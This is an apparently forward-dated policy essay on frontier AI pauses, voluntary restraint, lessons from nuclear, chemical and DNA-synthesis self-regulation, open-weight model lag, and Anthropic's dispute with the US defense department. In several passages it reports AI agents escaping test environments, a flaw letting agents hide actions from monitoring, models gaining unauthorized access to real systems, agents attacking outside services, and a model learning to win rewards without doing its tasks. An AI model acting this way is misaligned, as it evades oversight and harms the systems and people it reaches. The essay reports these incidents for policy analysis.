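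Outsiders had even less information about the September pause. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted on October 1. OpenAI announced this three weeks later. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defenses, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted.

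METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, did get some access. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October. Their review shows that outsiders can find problems a developer has missed, but METR and Redwood had no power to keep training stopped until they had checked the repairs.

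### Anthropic's restraint

In mid-August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI announced a pause days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026) describes it as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause. Given the dates, Anthropic was probably holding back some training at about the time it denied any need to slow down, so its public statements were a poor guide to what it was doing internally, even though it was being more careful than it claimed.

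Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes restraint that began before the July incidents:

- In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, after signs that the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks.
- In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.
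- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features.

Anthropic took these measures before anyone outside the company had been hurt, which partly answers the objection that companies act only after harm. But each measure also protected the company. A model that cheats in training is a worse product, and a thief who copies a model's weights takes Anthropic's most valuable property, so a purely commercial developer might have done much the same.

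Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company also held back Mythos itself from February to June, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. If this is accurate, it is the largest sacrifice on record that an AI company has made for restraint, but the estimate is Amodei's own, and he made it months afterwards.

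Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the best test so far of whether a company will stop without an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei denying that any incident caused the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. The loss is probably smaller, since the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

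Sceptics argue that nobody can audit the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the conditions for starting again, and Anthropic decides when it has met those conditions. The company also released two new models on November 9, so the delay affected a future product without interrupting current releases.

Anthropic's prospectus gives one reason to believe that the delay is real. In it, filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public in November, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The most convincing evidence for this voluntary restraint therefore depends on national securities law.

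The blog is less persuasive about the share price. It notes that the shares rose by about 7 percent on the day Amodei's essay appeared and concludes that investors did not regard the delay as a cost. But investors had known about the delay for five weeks, so the price may already have reflected it. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

### What rivals did with the time

A pause is probably harder to repeat if rivals exploit it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four of its Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If the report is right, Google kept up a fast pace after Hassabis had publicly backed the idea of slowing down. New releases do not prove that a company is neglecting safety, and Google may have trained these models before the September statements. Still, there is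 no public sign that any major rival stopped because OpenAI or Anthropic had.

The pauses did not obviously ruin any company either. OpenAI put off its plans to sell shares to the public, a decision that *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) connects with the company's safety work, but in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its own share sale, the largest ever, after warning investors that safety measures could slow it down and reduce its revenue. Investors will evidently accept a delay of a few weeks, but nobody has tested whether they would accept a year.

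### Developers who ask for outside limits

Many people inside these companies doubt that voluntary restraint can last. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

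Emery-Xu and colleagues made a similar argument two years earlier, but this time it comes from people who see the pressure firsthand. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later, however, and did not commit to slowing down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

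In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown and proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four largest developers had endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). The companies then signed the voluntary White House accord.

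Eleven weeks after the essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On November 30, Amodei made a second appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block training or releases.

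He also proposes limiting how soon developers can use a new AI model to build better ones. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a fair measure of how much longer Anthropic is prepared to wait if its rivals must wait too. If a company trained such a model every 120 days, Anthropic's rule would keep its newest model out of this research for about 12 percent of the time, and the proposed law would do so for 50 to 75 percent.

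On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

### Whether these calls serve the companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly argued that incumbents were writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would oversee the officials with the power to switch AI off.

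Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies more. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), OpenAI could easily afford it, but it would ruin a company with $10 million in revenue. Revenue thresholds like those in the state laws would deal with this, although safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits burden small companies most, so a large company might support them out of self-interest. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it mainly holds back the leading company and barely affects a start-up with an ordinary model. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would not ask for that rule, but a company worried about falling behind might. Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough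 that either could hope to gain from slowing the other.

A proposal can also serve a company and still be right. The companies' statements about their own weakness are more credible than their statements about the remedy, because a business that is selling shares has little reason to exaggerate how poorly it can control its products. Vague warnings about dangerous power may have been good advertising, but advertising is a poor explanation for reporting a break-in at another company.

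### What would settle the question

On the favorable reading of 2026, companies stopped more than once without being legally required to, in some cases before anyone was hurt. This contradicts the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. It also suggests developers care about more than the gains and penalties in the compliance condition, or that they expect an accident to be very expensive.

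On a sceptical reading, the companies mostly stopped after harm had occurred, for weeks rather than months, and on their own judgment. After its models attacked five services, OpenAI faced angry victims, lawmakers and customers, so pausing may have damaged the company less than carrying on. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi sensibly concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

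The sceptical reading is more relevant to preventing a catastrophe. The pauses were long enough to fix security flaws that engineers already knew how to fix. If a developer found that it could not control its next model and did not know why, it might have to wait years while others caught up. No frontier developer has done anything like that.

Pauses after a public accident cannot tell us much about whether one would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company genuinely committed to safety would pause after such an accident 95 percent of the time, and a company concerned only with its own interests would do so 80 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two types equally likely should, after seeing the pause, put the chance of genuine commitment at

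0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent,

which is hardly any change. Now suppose that there has been no accident and a rival is pulling ahead. If the committed company would hold back 60 percent of the time and the self-interested one 10 percent, seeing it hold back raises the estimate to

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86 percent.

The most informative observation would therefore be a company pausing for a long time, without an accident prompting it, while it was visibly losing its lead and outsiders could confirm what it had stopped.

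Anthropic's delay may provide something close to this in January 2027. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. If a competitor releases a clearly better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, that will be good evidence of commitment. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will learn little unless they know what standard it had to meet. Anthropic set strict exit criteria for the teams it reassigned in the spring. It could publish equivalent criteria for the January decision now and let its embedded evaluators report whether it has met them.

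The debate over AI legislation in the new Congress will also test whether companies mean their calls for regulation. A company that wants outside limits should support a specific bill that lets officials halt its own models, and should keep supporting it in private meetings and when amendments would cost the company money. If it praises regulation in essays while its lobbyists weaken the bill, Sacks's suspicion will seem much more justified.

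## Industry self-regulation with and without government behind it

The pauses of 2026 were decisions by individual companies about their own work. Other dangerous industries have set up bodies to police all their members, and some of these have decades of results. Supporters of private governance can cite nuclear power, where the industry's own inspectors are more intrusive than the government's. But the chemical industry's voluntary program did not make its members cut pollution any faster than other firms, a result that supporters of public rules can cite.

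### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the threat that a government will step in if an industry does not control itself. Companies then write and obey their own rules because they expect a law to be worse. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. But when the European Commission threatened to tighten the rules on freight that moves by a mix of road, rail and sea, self-regulation collapsed and the industry ended up with looser rules than before.

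The threat of a law against a whole industry gives its companies a reason to act together, but may give no single company a reason to comply. In an invented example, ten equal companies face a law that would cost each $50 million. Self-regulation would cost each $10 million and lower the chance of the law from 60 to 20 percent. It would save each company an average of 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million, more than the $10 million it costs, so the program is worth having.

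If one company quietly stops complying, it raises the chance of the law by 4 percentage points. Its expected loss is 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million, but it saves $10 million. All ten companies can make the same calculation, and if they act on it, none will comply. If a regulator could punish the defector alone, a one-in-four chance of a $50 million penalty would give it an expected loss of $12.5 million, which is more than it saves.

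### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. No law required them to join, but every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

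INPO sends inspection teams to each plant, partly made up of staff on loan from other utilities. They judge how well people do their work, which a check of the paperwork might miss. They then brief the chief executive and the plant's managers, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade that it keeps from the public. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the things that give the grades force. A chief executive whose plant does badly has to face other chief executives. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, chief executives and other senior managers make up INPO's board, and every member attends its annual conference.

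In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of this change, Rees calls it a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' shared fate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, likewise writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the utilities support INPO because they recognize that any one of them could harm the rest.

The law creates some of this shared fate, because the Price-Anderson Act requires plant owners to help pay for a severe accident at anyone else's plant. Devanney, a blogger who thinks poorly of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He probably exaggerates the law's role in founding INPO. In 1979 a utility owed at most about $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, and the industry was more afraid that one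 more accident would put it out of business. The limit has since risen above $150 million per reactor.

INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted, but the NRC could close a plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could rely mostly on embarrassment because a utility that ignored it risked having the NRC shut its plant.

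The results look good. Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, and the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. But all the utilities joined, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. Inspections by INPO and the NRC also failed to catch corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

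Nuclear operators also had two advantages that AI developers lack. First, a safe plant makes more money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Second, King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited competition between utilities, so a utility could teach another without losing customers to it.

INPO now has a holdout problem of its own. Only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot program for new kinds of reactor belongs to INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, cites the industry's strong safety culture as the reason. Nieh is probably right that INPO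 is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but utilities put up with INPO partly because of the NRC. When a presidential commission considered an oil industry version of INPO after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, its co-chairman wanted one only in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

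The industry was also under threat of legislation. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the association developed the program at about the time Congress was considering amendments to the Clean Air Act, and that the program closely resembles the accident rules Congress then passed. The threat may therefore have helped to start the program, which did not prevent the law from passing.

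Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but left results to each company. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without setting an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the findings. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a membership but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

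King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data that factories had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what a facility of that size and type would be expected to release. They then measured how much each firm improved on this measure from year to year.

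The firms that took part were dirtier than similar firms at the start and improved more slowly afterwards. The gap in improvement was about 0.045 points a year, on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the small number of firms that joined or left after 1990, so it cannot show that the program did harm, but there was no sign in either test that the program helped.

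Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. The association could truthfully have told the public that its members were polluting less, and only a comparison with other firms showed that the program had not caused the improvement. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

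King and Lenox attribute their result to opportunism. Firms with poor records had the most to gain from joining, because outsiders could no longer easily tell them from careful firms, and the pressure on them eased once they were in. They add that the members were protecting a shared reputation. A shared fishery eventually runs out of fish if fishermen cheat on catch limits, but a trade association can improve an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the chemical industry set up its self-regulatory body, an accident at one company did less damage to the others. The program therefore seems to have worked fairly well as public relations.

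One objection is that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that the data do not capture. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, tries to correct for this by predicting membership from pressures on a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but its plant in Louisiana does not become cleaner as a direct result. Members' plants still did no better than comparable plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the analysis, their air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to non-members' plants, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year.

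The program did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran 2013), a separate study of 2,963 plants, found that taking part improved members' safety. This is the best evidence from the chemical industry in favor of private rules, and accidents are closer to catastrophe than routine emissions are. An explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts publicity, so members had reasons to prevent one even without the threat of punishment. By the same logic, AI companies may do well at preventing embarrassing break-ins but badly at controlling risks that outsiders can't see.

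In 2005 Responsible Care began to require certification by outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a great deal from audits of AI companies, especially audits that check whether a company has followed its own procedures.

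### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Before filling an order, a supplier can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. The supplier pays for this screening, but nearly all the benefit goes to the public.

The leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* describes it as an industry-led body with voluntary standards for screening customers and orders. The consortium has long said that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

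*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the American think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial suppliers must screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. That reduction depends on attackers being unsure which suppliers screen. If 80 percent of suppliers screen perfectly and an attacker has to place three orders with suppliers picked at random, the chance that all three get through is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. But an attacker who knows of one supplier that does not screen can get every order through. The consortium publishes its list of members, which tells customers whom to trust but also shows which suppliers are not members.

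Screening coverage looks much worse when measured by number of companies instead of capacity. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Having a policy also does not guarantee good screening. In a 2023 test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders they should have stopped.

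Competition makes the problem worse over time. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that as DNA gets cheaper, suppliers that screen will find it harder to compete with those that don't. A hypothetical screening cost of $5 an order would add 5 percent to a $100 order but 25 percent to a $20 one. The consortium can expel a careless member, but that company can keep selling DNA, perhaps at lower prices than before.

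The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, promotes shared norms and builds tools for following them. Most governments, however, have no national oversight of dual-use research. The 2021 Global Health Security Index estimated that 94 percent of countries lack it, or about 183 of the 195 countries that *Jaime Yassif on the need for better safeguarding of bioscience* says the index covers. Many of those have little advanced biology to oversee, but King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found a comprehensive law in only one of the 27 countries with laboratories at the highest level of containment.

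Zakaria and colleagues say screening is now central to biosecurity policy in the United States, the EU, the UK and New Zealand, but the rules differ in force:

- In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.
- The UK published screening guidance in 2024, which suppliers may ignore.
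- The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025, which need the approval of the European Parliament and national governments.

Like the funding rules that followed Asilomar, the American approach does not cover buyers who use private money. The United States accounts for about 40 percent of the world market, according to IFP, so a binding American rule would reach many foreign suppliers that want American customers. Also encouragingly, Zakaria and colleagues write that many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen because their governments have not yet taken up the subject, not because anyone opposes it.

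### Whether frontier AI has what worked elsewhere

The table compares the three industries with frontier AI on the conditions that seem to separate INPO from the weaker programs.

| | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | DNA suppliers | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared liability for one member's accident** | Yes, by law and through reputation | Reputation only | Reputation only | Reputation only |
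| **Inspection** | Peers visit every plant | Companies assessed themselves | Voluntary standards | A few outside reviews, by invitation |
| **Power to expel** | A plant outside could lose its insurance | On paper, never used | An expelled company can keep selling | No membership that a developer needs |
| **Regulator in reserve** | The NRC can close a plant | Environmental regulators, but none enforced the codes | Depends on the country, often none | Strong in the EU, improvised in the United States |

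Congress could create shared liability by copying Price-Anderson. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, and the law charges the other four $2 billion each when one does. A developer would then expect to pay 4 × 0.01 × $2 billion = $80 million a year for its rivals' accidents. Inspections that halved that chance would save each company $40 million a year and all five $200 million, enough to pay for a large and well-qualified inspectorate. Like lawsuits, such charges would do little to deter a disaster too large for the companies to pay for.

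Inspection by peers is harder for AI companies to copy, because OpenAI would not let Google's engineers read its training code. Inspectors have to come from outside the industry, as METR and Redwood did for their review of OpenAI. Even then, researchers might not be able to tell whether the inspections worked. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required factories to report their emissions and made the reports public. Frontier developers publish nothing comparable, and their incident reports to the states are confidential, so nobody could run the same study on AI companies.

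The threat of expulsion from an industry body deters developers only if membership is valuable to them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but a developer can train and sell models without belonging to it. It would help if buyers, insurers and industry consortia adopted safety criteria, as Cibralic and colleagues suggest. If cloud companies rented their largest clusters only to developers that had passed an inspection, failing one would hurt a developer far more than a fine from California. But companies that agreed on such a boycott might break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

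The United States showed in June 2026 that it could halt a frontier model, but no industry body could have called on that power as INPO called on the NRC. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to that arrangement, since auditors would report an imminent danger to an official who could act on it. Until a similar law passes, the main legal threat to a careless American developer comes from the states and the EU. If Congress limited how strict state rules could be without creating a federal regulator, it would therefore also weaken one of the reasons companies have to regulate themselves.

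Some AI companies now ask for binding rules, which complicates the theory that the threat of legislation, or "shadow of hierarchy", makes industries regulate themselves. The threat puts no pressure on a company that wants the legislation. It works best on developers who expect to do better without rules, and these developers are also the least likely to accept an inspector voluntarily.

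## Developers, governments and harms that local rules do not reach

Even if every leading American developer accepted an inspector and did whatever the inspector asked, companies in China would still publish models that anyone can download. The inspector would have no say over how the US armed forces used AI, and a foreign agency would have no right to be told that an American model had broken into its systems. Each of these gaps caused problems in 2026.

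### How closely open-weight models follow

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so other people can download it, alter it and run it on their own machines. The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights, but the best open ones are not far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that they trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, and a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven.

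| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, January–May 2026** | General ability, combined from many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| **AISI, short tasks** | 70 separate hacking problems | 4 months for the best open model |
| **AISI, long tasks** | Attacks on simulated networks, which the model must plan and carry out alone | Just under 7 months |
| **Epoch AI, October 2026** | An index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

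To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the study period and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. This test is generous to open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher.

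The real gap may be larger. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot practice on. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some outside companies that host open models run them badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

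AISI's result rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the long ones. AISI gives the long tasks less weight because it had fewer of them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But CAISI, the US government's testing center, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both findings can be right, since a lag of a few months matters a lot when the leading models are improving quickly. In April, two closed models made unusually big advances in hacking, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them on the same schedule.

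Once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or ban dangerous users. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, helped with offensive hacking without resistance in a joint British and American test.

American rules on frontier AI may not apply to such models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act start at 10^26, about 17 times as much. If the estimate is right, Moonshot could have sold the model from an office in San Francisco without owing California a safety framework or an incident report. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models also leave out open models, according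 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

More countries also begin to matter. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that researchers studying AI catastrophe focus too much on the United States, China and Europe. Developers in India or Singapore could adapt a powerful open model, and data centers there could train new ones. Chip controls give the US government some influence over the data centers, but very little over a model someone has already downloaded.

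Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. A blanket ban on open weights would have taken that tool away.

### What a lone pause gives up

If a developer stops work while its rivals continue, its lead at the end of the pause is

lead = rivals' lag − (rivals' pace × length of the pause),

where a pace of 1 means that rivals advance as fast as before. If they trail by four months and keep their pace, a six-month pause gives

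4 − (1 × 6) = −2,

so the rivals end up two months ahead of the developer that paused. The table shows where that developer would stand under other assumptions.

| Rivals' pace during a six-month pause | Rivals start 4 months behind | Rivals start 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Full pace** | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| **Three-quarters** | Half a month behind | 2.5 months ahead |
| **Half** | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |

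A single company's lead is probably shorter than four months, because its nearest rivals are other closed developers. If OpenAI were one month behind Anthropic, a six-month pause at Anthropic would put OpenAI five months ahead. The lag of open-weight models is more useful for judging a pause by all closed developers together, such as one Congress might impose on American companies.

The calculation also assumes that the paused developer learns nothing during the pause, that released models show each company's progress, and that a four-month lag takes four months to close. The assumption most likely to be wrong is that followers keep their pace. They can copy ideas that the leaders publish or reveal through their products, and they can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking.

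Followers that depend on the leaders in this way would catch up to the point where the leaders stopped and then slow down. In the example with a four-month lag, the paused developer keeps some lead as long as its rivals' average pace is below two-thirds of normal. Nobody knows whether rivals would slow that much, because no leader has stopped long enough to find out.

A joint pause by closed developers could also leave defenders unprepared for new hacking abilities if it lasts longer than the lag. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders, who already have the best closed models, to prepare before attackers get similar ones. If open-weight developers took the lead during a pause, the new abilities could appear first in a model that anyone can download.

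Supporters of a pause can reply that fewer active developers still means fewer chances of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five frontier developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent. If one developer stops for six months, halving its risk for that year, the figure falls to 1 − (0.99^4 × 0.995), or 4.4 percent. If all five stop for six months, it falls to about 2.5 percent.

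The reply is correct, but the benefit of a lone pause is small. It would disappear if the other four developers cut corners for a chance to take the lead and each one's risk rose from 1 percent to a little over 1.12 percent. A pause also does nothing about misuse of models that are already public. Pausing makes more sense for a developer that has found a specific danger in its own next model, because its own risk is then far above average and stopping removes much more of the total risk.

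### Anthropic's limits on military use

A developer can try to restrain its own government by writing limits into a sales contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The department wanted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

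After negotiations failed, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He signed the formal decision four days later, on March 3, 2026. The label lets the department bar its contractors from using the company's products in defense work, so Anthropic could lose other companies' business as well as the department's.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27 a federal court in California rejected the label under the first statute, which deals with sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court permanently barred the department from applying that label.

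Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one. That act covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The department had skipped steps the act requires before such a decision, but the majority called this a harmless error.

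Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

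On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. The government opposed it on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the second label stands, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises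 defense contractors to treat it as binding.

The dispute shows that a company can withhold its own product but cannot stop its government from doing what the product would have helped with. The department can buy from another developer, and Google had already dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The majority also made refusal riskier by holding that the label resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. A company that kept quiet about its policy views could therefore still face the same penalty for refusing.

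Government purchasing can therefore discourage developers from restricting how their models are used. In this case, one of the world's largest customers punished a developer for keeping a restriction, whereas Cibralic and colleagues hope that large customers will demand evidence of safety before they buy. The former officials warned the court that other developers might decide not to limit how customers use their models, which is a reasonable fear.

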